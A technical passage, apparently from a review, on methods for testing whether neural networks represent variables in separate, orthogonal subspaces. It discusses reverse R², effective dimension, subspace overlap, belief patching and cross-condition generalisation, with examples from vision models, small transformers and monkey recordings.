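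The number of variables also limits how high reverse R² can go. A linear function of r independent variables can vary in at most r dimensions. The r dimensions that contain the most variance are the first r principal components, the perpendicular directions obtained by taking the direction of greatest variance, then the greatest among those perpendicular to it, and so on. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along these components, then reverse R² cannot exceed the ceiling

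C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r)/(λ₁ + … + λ_d).

In the three-unit network, two variables can account for a share of at most (2 + 1)/4, or 0.75. Size and brightness account for two thirds of that maximum.

The second diagnostic, spectral concentration, measures how well the variables align with the leading principal components. It keeps the first r components, rescales each to variance 1 and computes reverse R², which is then the average fraction of each component's variance that a linear function of the variables explains. In the three-unit network it is 0.5, because the first component depends only on texture and the second is a function of size and brightness. The third diagnostic trains a probe on pictures in one drawing style and tests it on pictures in another.

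### A simulation with known variables

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried these measures on a small network with two known variables. A fixed set of 256 random cosines turned the variables into an input, and a network with one hidden layer turned this input into activations of the same width as the hidden layer. The researchers trained some of the networks to report the variables through a linear readout and left others untrained. At a width of 1,024, the results were:

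| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 | about 1 |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

Reverse R² distinguishes the networks, including the two trained ones from each other, whereas forward R² does not distinguish any of them. Weight decay pushes the variables into directions with more variance because it penalises large weights, which are needed to read a variable from a direction with little variance. Without weight decay, the network solves the task equally well, but about a fifth of its variance is not linearly related to the two variables.

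The relative measures separate the networks less clearly. The random network reaches roughly 0.8 of its ceiling, and its spectral concentration is 0.71. Two variables that shape a simple input can dominate the leading components of a random network too. The variables already account for about 0.25 of the variance in the 256 cosines, before any network processes them.

### DINOv3 and cartoon scenes

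To test a large vision model, the researchers built SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. The same layouts appear in two styles, underwater and Western, with 10,000 pictures in each. The variables are the twelve coordinates of the people and animals. The main model was DINOv3-B/16, which was trained on unlabelled images and represents each picture as 768 numbers.

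Linear probes predicted the positions with an average R² of 0.88 in the trained network, compared with 0.33 in the same architecture with random weights. Part of that gap came from using a fixed penalty on large probe weights, which restrains the random network's probe more because its activations have far less variance. When the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, the random network reached 0.66 and the trained one 0.91. An unsuitable penalty for the baseline can therefore make training look more important than it was.

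Reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one. On the underwater scenes, the positions' share was 35 per cent of the ceiling with trained weights and 5 per cent with random weights. Spectral concentration was 0.26 for the trained model and 0.03 for the random one. Training thus greatly increased the positions' share of the activation, but most of the variance still came from elsewhere.

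For the style test, the researchers averaged the model's activations over all regions of the picture and subtracted each style's mean. They report correlations between predicted and true positions:

| Weights | Same style | Other style |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Kutluozen and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence of learned structure, because the gap between trained and random weights is as large across styles as within one. But correlation ignores errors of scale. In a related test on the model's summary vectors, the transferred probe's R² fell as low as −58.8. After the researchers rescaled its predictions using half of the new style's pictures, the R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, against 0.01 and 0.02 for random weights. Some other models did little or no better than their random versions in the cross-style test.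 CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, had a cross-style correlation of 0.34, against 0.31 for its random version, and ResNet-50 did worse than its random version.

Within the DINOv3 family, decoding and variance share moved in opposite directions:

| Model | Dimensions | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Fraction of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 384 | 0.86 | 0.257 | 0.38 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 768 | 0.91 | 0.188 | 0.31 |
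| DINOv3-L/16 | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.169 | 0.26 |

The probe decodes positions better from the largest model than from the smallest, but the positions account for a smaller share of the largest model's activity. A plausible reason is that larger models represent more properties of a picture. There is no reason to expect twelve coordinates chosen by an experimenter to account for most of the variance in a general-purpose model's activity.

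### When the random network has the higher share

Kutluozen and colleagues also tested DINOv3-B/16 on three standard sets of simpler pictures, which each show a single object against a plain background. The comparison often reversed on these pictures. Each cell gives the trained model's result first and the random model's second.

| Dataset | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Fraction of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
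| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

In these pictures, a few properties, such as position and colour, explain much of the variation in the pixels. On 3D Shapes, the properties had a reverse R² of 0.84 on the raw pixels, compared with 0.17 for positions in SVG-World. A random network whose activations stay close to its input keeps this share without any training. The random networks' activations also varied mostly along a few directions, so their ceilings were high. Dividing by the ceiling reversed the comparison on MPI3D but not on the other two sets.

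The results also depend on how the variables are coded. On 3D Shapes, DINOv3's reverse R² was 0.56 below that of its random version when cyclic properties were coded as a sine and a cosine, but 0.08 above it when every property was coded as a plain number. The difference kept the same sign under all three codings tested for four of the six combinations of transformer and dataset. The researchers conclude that comparisons of reverse R² are meaningful only for a fully specified set of variables and should not be used to score a model's quality.

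### What the share implies about overlap

A low reverse R² does not show that a variable overlaps with others. Kutluozen and colleagues give an example in their proof. Let k variables of variance 1 have one coordinate each, and add M further coordinates of variance s² that are uncorrelated with the variables. A probe recovers every variable exactly, but

reverse R² = k/(k + s²M).

With k = 2, M = 766 and s² = 4, reverse R² is 0.0007. The ceiling is 0.0026, so the variables account for only a quarter of the share they could. Spectral concentration is 0 because unrelated activity fills the leading components. Yet the code is additive, the two variables are at right angles to each other and to everything else, and each has a coordinate to itself.

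A high reverse R² doesn't imply orthogonality either. In the oblique disc code, size and brightness determine the activation completely and linearly, so reverse R² and spectral concentration are both 1. An invertible linear transformation leaves a reverse R² of 1 unchanged, as it does forward R², however much it changes the angles between directions.

A reverse R² close to 1 does support a different claim, that the code is additive. If a linear function of the variables explains nearly all of the activation's variance, any interaction terms must be small. In the joint disc code, with all four combinations equally common, size and brightness each explain a third of the variance, and their XOR explains the remaining third. The reverse R² for size and brightness is therefore two thirds, which shows that they don't fully explain the code. But the ceiling for two variables is also two thirds,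 so dividing by it gives a perfect score. The raw value should therefore appear beside the ratio.

Reverse R² can be low even when all contributions are additive, because the experimenter may have left out a variable or the network may represent one along a curve. To find out whether two variables overlap, a researcher has to compare their subspaces directly, counting the dimensions each one uses.

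### Reading a quantity that the network never computed

A low reverse R² does not identify what else the activation contains. It may contain the input itself, and if a network merely passes its input along, probes can accurately decode many quantities the network has not computed. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, use the term "readout fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from such a probe that the network computed the quantity.

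They studied networks that estimate a stimulus from the noisy responses of two groups of 50 simulated neurons. How strongly each group responds varies from trial to trial, so the best estimate must account for each group's reliability. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of each possible stimulus value given the responses. In earlier work, a network trained on this task was frozen and attached to a larger network with a third group of neurons. The larger network combined all three groups optimally, which suggested that the frozen part represented the posterior.

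Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a "copycat" network, whose hidden layer copies its input, would pass the same test, because the input contains everything needed to calculate the posterior and the later layers can do the calculation. They therefore trained one nonlinear probe to recover the posterior from the hidden layer and another to reconstruct the input from it. If the layer has computed the posterior and discarded the other information in the input, the first probe should succeed and the second should fail.

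The trained networks' posteriors were decodable, but in most cases the networks had compressed the input no more than the copycat had. An earlier version of the work, *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), varied the size of the starting weights and found no setting in which the networks compressed their input adequately. Kalburge and Lengyel also trained recurrent networks to track a changing value over time. These networks discarded some of their input, especially older measurements, but far less than the optimal method would, and their posteriors were harder to decode than the copycat's.

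A network can keep its input and still represent the posterior separately. Kalburge and Lengyel count a representation as weakly probabilistic if a linear probe can read the posterior from one subspace and the leftover information lies in directions the probe does not use. They tested for this by comparing linear with nonlinear probes. In the original task, the test could not distinguish the networks. The logarithm of the posterior is a linear function of the input neurons' activity there, so a linear probe also succeeds on the copycat.

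A harder task required the sum of two stimuli, one for each group of neurons. The copycat's posterior was less accessible to a linear probe in this task. The trained networks did better than the copycat but worse than a network built to encode the posterior linearly. But the gap between linear and nonlinear probes in the trained networks did not differ significantly from the gap in untrained networks.

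## Measuring how many dimensions are used and how far subspaces overlap

A linear probe can read a variable perfectly from a joint, oblique or factored code. But these codes differ in how many dimensions they use and in the angles between the variables' subspaces, and researchers who know the variables can measure both. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, measured both in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the transformers on synthetic data, which let them calculate in advance what each code would look like.

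### Two codes for the same beliefs

The data came from processes similar to hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes at random, and at each step it emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on the state. Someone who sees only the symbols can calculate how probable each state is. These probabilities form the belief state, or predictive vector, which contains everything in the past symbols that helps predict future ones.

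One model in the experiment, Mess3, has three states and three symbols. At each step it keeps its state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.6, or each of the other symbols with probability 0.2. The belief over states starts at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). After the first symbol appears once, the belief is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and after it appears again, about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13). The three probabilities always sum to 1, so the belief varies in only two dimensions.

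Shai and colleagues ran five such generators, or factors, in parallel. Three were copies of Mess3. The other two were copies of Bloch Walk, a process with four symbols. Its predictive vector also has three entries and varies in two dimensions, but the entries are not probabilities. At each step, the five symbols together determined one of 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. The transformer learned to predict the next token from the tokens alone, and a token's number does not show that it stands for five separate symbols.

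A joint code has one entry for each combination of the factors' entries. That makes 3⁵ = 243 entries, which vary in 242 dimensions because of the fixed total. A factored code keeps the five beliefs in orthogonal subspaces of two dimensions each, or 10 dimensions in all. For N factors whose predictive vectors have d₁, …, d_N entries, the two counts are

joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1).

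Neither code loses information here. The factors run independently and each token reveals all five symbols, so the joint belief is always the product of the separate beliefs.

An example with two factors, each with two states, shows why regression succeeds under both codes. Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second factor are in their first state. The factored code is (p, q), and the joint code is (pq, p(1−q), (1−p)q, (1−p)(1−q)). The first two entries of the joint code add up to p, so a linear readout with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) recovers p exactly, much as a probe recovered size from the joint disc code. With five factors, the probability that one factor is in a given state is the sum of the matching joint entries over all states of the other four, which is also a linear readout. Linear regression recovered the beliefs about all five factors accurately from the trained transformer,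 but it could have done so under either code.

### Counting dimensions

The joint code for two factors varies in three dimensions, although p and q determine it completely. Its points lie on a curved surface because the product pq is not a linear function of p and q. Similarly, ten numbers determine the joint belief for five factors, but its points spread over all 242 dimensions. Principal components measure this spread, so they can distinguish the two codes.

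The cumulative explained variance is the share of the total variance along the first k principal components, the same ratio as the ceiling C_r on reverse R². Shai and colleagues define the effective dimension as the smallest k for which this ratio reaches 0.95. The effective dimension is 10 for the factored code and 135 for the joint code. The joint code's value is below 242 because some of its dimensions contain very little variance.

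Before training, the transformer's activations had an effective dimension of about 100. It briefly fell below 10 early in training and then settled at 11. The network was 120 dimensions wide, too narrow for the joint code, but a network with 480 dimensions also used only about as many as the factored code needs. Weight decay does not explain the result, because the researchers trained without it.

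Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward, gave less clear results. A simple recurrent network with 32 units needed about 10 components to explain 95 per cent of the variance, but one with 64 units needed about 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains, spread its variance more widely even with 32 units. Among the networks tested, only a 256-unit network was large enough for the joint code, and its variance curve was still much closer to the factored prediction. Linear regression recovered all five factors from every network.

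Training the recurrent connections seems to help a network keep variables separate. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) compares a fully trained recurrent network with an echo state network, in which only the input and output connections are trained. After one observation, the principal components of both networks' beliefs looked factored. By the last observation, the echo state network had mixed the variables, while the fully trained network still kept them separate.

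A dimension count gives little information about the angles between variables' directions. The oblique and aligned disc codes both use two dimensions. Strong overlap lowers the effective dimension. If two variables have equal variance and their directions are 8 degrees apart, the first component contains 99.5 per cent of the variance, so the effective dimension is 1. The count also leaves out the last 5 per cent of the variance, and a probe can read a variable from directions that contain very little variance. An effective dimension of 11 therefore rules out a joint code as the main source of variance, but there could still be a joint code with little variance in the remaining dimensions.

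### Finding each factor's subspace

To measure the angles between subspaces, Shai and colleagues first found the subspace that each factor uses. In their "vary-one" procedure, they fixed the symbol sequences of four factors, ran the network on many sequences for the fifth, and subtracted the average activation of this group of runs. They repeated this with many sets of fixed sequences, pooled the results, and computed the principal components. The first k components define a k-dimensional subspace for the factor that varied.

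In an additive code, the fixed factors contribute the same vector to every activation in a group, so subtracting the group's average removes them. In a joint code, they still affect what remains after the subtraction. In the two-factor example, raising p moves the joint code along (q, 1−q, −q, −(1−q)), which depends on q. Pooling over different values of q therefore produces a two-dimensional subspace for a belief that varies in one dimension. With five three-state factors, each factor's subspace would have 2 × 3⁴ = 162 dimensions in a joint code, compared with 2 in a factored one.

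In the trained transformer, the first two components accounted for far more variance than the others for every factor. The two Bloch Walk factors each needed four components to reach 95 per cent of the variance, perhaps partly because the network also represents which symbol each factor has just emitted. After training, its token embeddings varied in about 12 dimensions, the number needed to identify one symbol from each factor (two for each factor with three symbols and three for each factor with four).

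The procedure works only if an experimenter can change one factor and hold the others fixed. Shai and colleagues also trained a transformer on a chain of factors, where each factor's behaviour depended on the symbols of earlier ones. The joint belief was still a product of separate beliefs, and the network's effective dimension was 10. For such data, they propose instead using the subspace spanned by each factor's probe weights. But probe directions can differ from encoding directions, so this method may give different angles.

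### Comparing the sum with the union

Once each factor has a subspace, a simple test compares the sum of their dimensions with the dimension of their union, the space they span together. For two subspaces A and B, linear algebra gives

dim(A) + dim(B) − dim(A + B) = dim(A ∩ B),

where A + B is the union in this sense and A ∩ B contains the directions they share. Before training, the sum of the five effective dimensions was far larger than that of the union. After training, the sum was 14 and the union 12, which Shai and colleagues interpret as approximate but not exact orthogonality.

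The formula itself supports a weaker conclusion. If the subspaces' dimensions add up to the dimension of their union, the subspaces share no direction, but they may not be orthogonal. With effective dimensions, the test detects strong overlap but not moderate overlap. For two directions with equal variance at an angle θ, the first principal component captures a share (1 + cosθ)/2 of the variance. The effective dimension of the union falls below 2 only when θ is less than about 26 degrees.

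### Measuring overlap

The angle itself requires another measure. Let Q_A and Q_B be matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines of the principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines. The normalised subspace overlap is

overlap(A, B) = (σ₁² + … + σ_m²)/m,

where m is the dimension of the smaller subspace. For two lines this is cos²θ, so lines 45 degrees apart have an overlap of 0.5. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular also have an overlap of 0.5.

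The codes for two two-state factors show why researchers need both tests:

| Code | Activation | Probe R² | Sum of dimensions | Dimension of union | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factored | (p, q) | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Oblique | (p + q, q) | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Joint | (pq, p(1−q), (1−p)q, (1−p)(1−q)) | 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 | 0.5 |

Measuring overlap alone does not distinguish the oblique code from the joint one, and comparing dimensions does not distinguish it from the factored one.

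Low overlap can also arise by chance. Two random planes in a 120-dimensional space have an average overlap of 2/120, or about 0.02. Shai and colleagues therefore compared the trained transformer with randomly initialised ones, whose factor subspaces overlapped substantially because an untrained network gives each of the 432 tokens an unrelated random vector. Changing any factor swaps some of these vectors for others, so all five factors move the activation through much the same space.

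Training greatly reduced the overlap for all ten pairs of factors, but only in the first two components of each subspace. Regression on these two components recovered most of the belief geometry, and the later components contained little variance. The evidence for orthogonality therefore covers only the two dimensions per factor that the theory predicts, not everything in the activations that varies with a factor.

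### Agents that respond to each other

In these experiments, the factors either ran independently or influence ran in only one direction. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, studied agents that influence each other. Each agent is a small random machine that receives the other agent's symbol, updates its memory and emits a symbol in reply. They prove that if an observer sees both streams of symbols and starts with independent beliefs about the two agents, the joint belief remains a product of separate beliefs about each. One agent's part must also include its latest symbol, which the other has yet to process. In the main example, the joint code has 3 × 4 − 1 = 11 dimensions and the factored code has 2 + 3 = 5.

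They also prove that any pair of symbol streams can be described as two agents in feedback, so the existence of such a description is not evidence about a process. The description saves dimensions only when the agents' memories are small compared with their combination.

Ehrlich and colleagues trained a transformer on the two streams. With one ordering of the agents, linear probes recovered both agents' beliefs with an R² of at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 afterwards. Probes fitted to shuffled beliefs failed throughout, so memorisation does not explain the probes' success before training. Random weights already made much of the information linearly readable, as in the untrained networks of the previous section.

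Dimension counts were more informative about the effect of training. In a version of the game "telephone", each of N agents passed its symbol to the next. The joint code has 9^N − 1 dimensions and the factored code has 8N, or 728 and 24 for three agents. The beliefs do not spread evenly over these dimensions, so Ehrlich and colleagues compared effective dimensions. The joint code would have needed 19, 52 and 124 components for three, four and five agents. In each case, the trained network's count was within one component of the factored prediction, which was 2.5 to 11 times smaller than the joint code's. The network was 120 dimensions wide, so it had room for most of the joint code's variance with three or four agents.

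Ehrlich and colleagues point out that one cannot use principal components to count features stored in superposition. They treat their counts as limits on the part of the code that represents beliefs linearly.

The researchers found the agents' subspaces by fitting a linear function from all the agents' beliefs to the activations, the same direction of regression as in reverse R². The subspaces were not orthogonal, and between 13 and 58 per cent of one agent's subspace, depending on the process, lay within the subspace of the others. The representation therefore used about as few dimensions as a factored code, but its subspaces overlapped considerably, more like the oblique disc code with several dimensions per variable.

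### Changing one agent's belief

Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the network's predictions depend on these subspaces. In "belief patching", they take one agent's belief from another sequence and add to the activation the vector that should replace the original belief with it. They then compare the network's prediction with the one that Bayes' rule gives if only that agent's belief has changed. Their measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The score is

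1 − KL(edited prediction, target)/KL(unedited prediction, target),

so a perfect edit scores 100 per cent and an edit with no effect scores 0. In the main example, patching either agent's belief closed about 98 per cent of the gap. Partial edits, which moved the belief only some of the way, also produced predictions close to those of Bayes' rule.

The researchers made the edit after the last layer, where only a normalisation step and the final readout remain. The result shows that the output depends on each agent's belief through these directions, but not that earlier layers update the two beliefs separately.

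Patching worked only with directions fitted to predict activations from beliefs. The probe directions for a factor were nearly perpendicular to these directions, with an average overlap of 0.05. The researchers report that probes sometimes used directions with little variance and little effect on the output.

Patching closed more than 96 per cent of the gap between the prediction and the target on every process except the two that included a "simple nonunifilar source", a two-state model in which the same symbol can lead to different states. In one of these processes, it closed 74 per cent of the gap for one agent and 90 per cent for the other. In the second process, the scores were 69 and −41 per cent, where the negative score means that the edit moved the prediction further from the target. Removing the part of the edit that lay in the other agent's subspace raised that score to only 14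 per cent. The subspaces overlapped no more in these two processes than in some where patching worked, and Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why it failed.

### When separate beliefs are not enough

A factored code loses information if the beliefs about different factors become correlated. Shai and colleagues produced such correlations by replacing each token with a random one with probability ε. Suppose there are two factors with two states each, and all four combinations are equally likely at first. A token then arrives that has a one-half chance of being genuine and, if genuine, shows that both factors are in their first state. The probability that both are in their first state is now ½ + ½ × ¼ = 0.625. Each factor alone is in its first state with probability 0.75, so a factored code that stores only these two probabilities implies 0.75² = 0.5625 for both.

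The researchers tried eight noise levels, from no noise to ε = 0.5. In every run, the effective dimension first fell to about 10 within a few hundred training steps. It stayed near 10 for ε up to 0.05. At higher noise levels, the network later used more dimensions and predicted better. Even at ε = 0.5, its variance curve ended closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias toward factoring, meaning that they tend to find factored codes even when other codes would predict better. A simpler possible explanation for the order of learning is that the separate beliefs account for most of the achievable improvement in prediction, so gradient descent would tend to learn them first without any special bias. In these runs, they also measured dimensions but not angles, so the early code may have been oblique.

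Hiding symbols has a similar effect to adding noise. Ehrlich and colleagues built pairs of agents with five internal states each and trained some transformers on both agents' symbols and others on only one agent's. An observer who can't see one agent's symbols has to average over what they might have been, and an average of products is usually not a product. For the pair they analysed in detail, they calculated an exact effective dimension of 8 when both agents' symbols were visible and 22 when one agent's were hidden.

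The trained networks also needed more components when one agent was hidden, on average 28 or 27 depending on which agent it was, compared with 16 when both were visible. The increase appeared in all ten comparisons between networks trained on the same pair of agents, but it was not consistent when the researchers counted the components needed for 80 per cent of the variance. Even with both agents visible, the networks used about twice as many dimensions as the beliefs required, so a large part of their activity represented something else.

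### Correct outputs from fractured mechanisms

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept through several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, where "factored" means that capabilities do not interfere with each other. This is closer to saying that each capability can be changed on its own than to saying that capabilities occupy orthogonal subspaces.

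Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small neural network drew each picture by turning the coordinates of every pixel into a colour. The researchers took a network that draws a skull and converted its architecture without changing its output. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the converted architecture, starting from random weights, until its picture looked identical to the first network's.

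The networks take only pixel positions as input, so the researchers could draw each hidden neuron's activity as a picture. In the bred network, symmetry appeared in early layers, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network showed no symmetry before its output layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network could widen the mouth or close one eye, whereas in the trained network it distorted the whole skull.

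Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network contained an orderly code that was rotated relative to its neurons, like the rotated disc code. They examined principal components and varied the weights in random directions, neither of which depends on individual neurons lining up with features. The network still looked disorganised, but they judged this by eye and did not measure dimensions or subspace overlap.

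They also suggest that larger models may have the same problem. For example, GPT-3 correctly counted a mixed set of pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues argue that better answers could come either from a unified procedure or from separate procedures that cover more cases. Such errors are weak evidence about internal structure, because a network with a single counting mechanism could also fail to apply it to some inputs.

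Shai and colleagues describe their results as a reason for optimism about representations, but their experiments and those of Kumar and colleagues test different properties. A network could use separate mechanisms to compute the same belief in two contexts and write it to the same subspace. This network would pass every test of dimension and overlap but still be fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense.

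The training data also differed. The transformers learned from practically unlimited sequences in which the factors varied in many combinations. Each picture network learned a single image, which contains no examples of a skull's mouth changing while its eyes stay the same. The bred networks show that a network can still represent such features separately, but *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that ordinary training seldom finds these solutions because they are rare among the solutions to a given problem.

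Changing the training objective can make gradient descent produce more regular representations. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a butterfly and added a second network, trained to compress and reconstruct the first one's activations. Penalising the first network when this reconstruction failed made its hidden patterns visibly more regular. In a transformer trained with weight decay to do division modulo 97, adding the penalty cut the training steps needed to solve unseen problems by a factor of about 12.

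Neither skull network shows what happens when training data contain many variations of the same object. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network to draw two, four, eight or more skulls, to test whether it eventually learns their symmetry as a single rule or only adds more separate mechanisms.

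## Training the probe in one condition and testing it in another

Comparing subspaces requires an estimate of each variable's subspace. A researcher who has only a probe can instead train it on inputs where a second variable has one value and test it on inputs where the second variable has a different value. Suppose a probe learns to tell small discs from large ones using only dim discs. If brightness doesn't change how the network represents size, the probe should also work on bright discs.

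Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call a probe's accuracy on such tests its cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). A condition is one combination of values, such as "large and bright". In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher holds back some examples from every condition, so the training data still contain other large, bright discs and the probe only has to generalise over noise. For CCGP, the researcher holds back whole conditions, then averages the accuracy over every possible choice of training conditions. With two equally common classes, chance is 50 per cent.

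### Four points

Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and let the activation be a·u + b·v, without noise. A researcher trains a maximum-margin probe for a using only the two points where b is 0. Such a probe places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class, so the boundary lies halfway between the two points, perpendicular to the line joining them.

In the factored code, u is (1, 0) and v is (0, 1). The training points are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the probe classifies a as 1 whenever the first coordinate exceeds ½. It correctly classifies both test points, (0, 1) and (1, 1), where b is 1.

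Now let v be (0.8, 0.6), so that cosθ is 0.8. The training points and the probe are the same as before. Changing b from 0 to 1 now adds 0.8 to the first coordinate, which puts the test points at (0.8, 0.6) and (1.8, 0.6). The probe classifies a as 1 for both, so its accuracy falls to 50 per cent. Ordinary cross-validation would give 100 per cent on this code, because a probe trained on all four conditions can cancel the effect of b.

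The probe fails here only because its threshold is in the wrong place. Going from a = 0 to a = 1 moves the activation by (1, 0) whatever the value of b. Subtracting the mean of all examples that share a value of b puts both pairs of points at (−½, 0) and (½, 0), and the probe then transfers perfectly. This centring works best if a is equally common at both values of b, since otherwise the subtraction shifts the threshold.

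Without centring, transfer succeeds as long as b moves the activation along u by less than half as much as a does. If u and v have the same length, they must be between 60 and 120 degrees apart. If v is longer, they must be closer to perpendicular.

In the joint code, the training points are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), which give the probe weights (−1, 0, 1, 0) and a threshold of 0. The test points, (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), both give a reading of 0, exactly at the threshold. Any noise therefore decides the answer, and accuracy is at chance. Centring doesn't change this.

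| Code | Ordinary cross-validation | Transfer | Transfer after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Additive, cosθ = 0.8 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Joint | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Transfer after centring tests whether changing *a* moves the activation in parallel directions in the two conditions. Without centring, it also tests whether the directions for *a* and *b* overlap. Running both versions shows which problem a failing probe has. Kutluozen and colleagues subtracted each drawing style's mean before they tested probes of vision models across styles, so their result is weak evidence about overlap between style and position. Uncentred transfer can succeed when the directions for *a* and *b* are 60 degrees apart, and only stricter requirements guarantee that they are orthogonal.

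### Parallelism and shattering

Researchers can also measure parallelism without training a probe. With four conditions, they take one vector from a = 0 to a = 1 with b = 0 and another with b = 1, then compute the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine is 1 for both additive codes above and 0 for the joint code.

Bernardi and colleagues' parallelism score extends this to more conditions. For example, a variable might divide eight conditions into two groups of four. Pairing each condition in one group with a different condition in the other gives four vectors, with six angles between them. There are 24 ways to form the pairs, and the score is the highest average cosine any of them gives, so the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance which conditions correspond. Taking the highest value raises the score even for random data, so it needs a baseline from shuffled data.

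A high parallelism score doesn't guarantee transfer. Bernardi and colleagues note that transfer can fail when the conditions form a parallelogram, as in the example with cosθ = 0.8. It can also fail when the test conditions lie much closer together than the training conditions, or when the shape of the noise tilts the probe.

Their third measure, shattering dimensionality, is the average accuracy of ordinary cross-validated probes over all balanced dichotomies, which are the ways of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. It describes how many different distinctions a linear probe can make. Four conditions have three balanced dichotomies (a, b and their XOR), and eight conditions have 35. Shattering dimensionality is 1 for the joint code. For the factored code it is at most 0.92, because a linear probe can classify at most three of the four corners correctly for the XOR.

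Despite its name, this measure is an accuracy, not a number of dimensions. It can be high even when a few principal components contain most of the variance, as long as noise is low along the directions the probes use.

### Between the square and the tetrahedron

A code can support both transfer and the XOR. Start with the factored code and add a third coordinate that contains the XOR, multiplied by a number δ:

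h = (a, b, δ·XOR(a, b)).

When δ is 0, the four points form a square. When δ is 1, they are equally far apart and form a regular tetrahedron, as in the joint code. Without noise, a probe can read the XOR from the third coordinate for any δ above 0.

If the researcher trains a probe for a only on inputs where b is 0, a and the XOR always agree, so the probe uses both and has the weights (1, 0, δ). Its readings on these inputs are 0 for a = 0 and 1 + δ² for a = 1, and the threshold lies halfway between them. Where b is 1, the XOR is the opposite of a, and the readings are δ² for a = 0 and 1 for a = 1. The probe still classifies a correctly whenever δ is less than 1.

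For example, if δ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.625 and the test readings are 0.25 and 1. The probe classifies both test points correctly, but they are only 60 per cent as far from the boundary as the training points, so noise causes more errors in the new condition. The parallelism score is also 0.6, so perfect transfer doesn't require perfectly parallel directions. If δ is greater than 1, the probe gets both test points wrong.

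### Monkeys that infer a hidden context

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys, 629 of them in the hippocampus and the rest in two frontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. A correct response earned a reward for only two of the images. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image switched without warning.

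The monkeys seemed to treat the two sets of rules as two contexts. Just after the rules switched, they usually got the first image wrong, but then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules.

Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. These splits, or dichotomies, include the context, the reward value and the correct action. To measure cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), the researchers trained each probe on three conditions from each side of a dichotomy and tested it on the remaining two. A probe can transfer well or badly by chance even when the conditions are arranged randomly, so they compared the results with simulations that moved each condition's average activity to a random position.

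Just before an image appeared, probes could decode most of the 35 dichotomies of the previous trial from the hippocampus, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Few of these probes transferred to conditions they had not been trained on. Probes for context and value transferred in all three areas, but probes for action transferred only in the two frontal areas, although ordinary probes could also decode action from the hippocampus. After the image appeared, probes decoded context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 per cent accuracy, but cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the image appeared, decoding accuracy was similar, but CCGP was about 80 per cent.

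Shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75 before the image and 0.88 or 0.89 after it. A purely factored code could not explain these values. The researchers simulated such codes by placing the eight conditions at the corners of a box and adjusting its sides to match the measured CCGP. The simulated codes always had lower shattering dimensionality than the recorded brain activity, which was more like a square with some XOR added, but with three variables instead of two.

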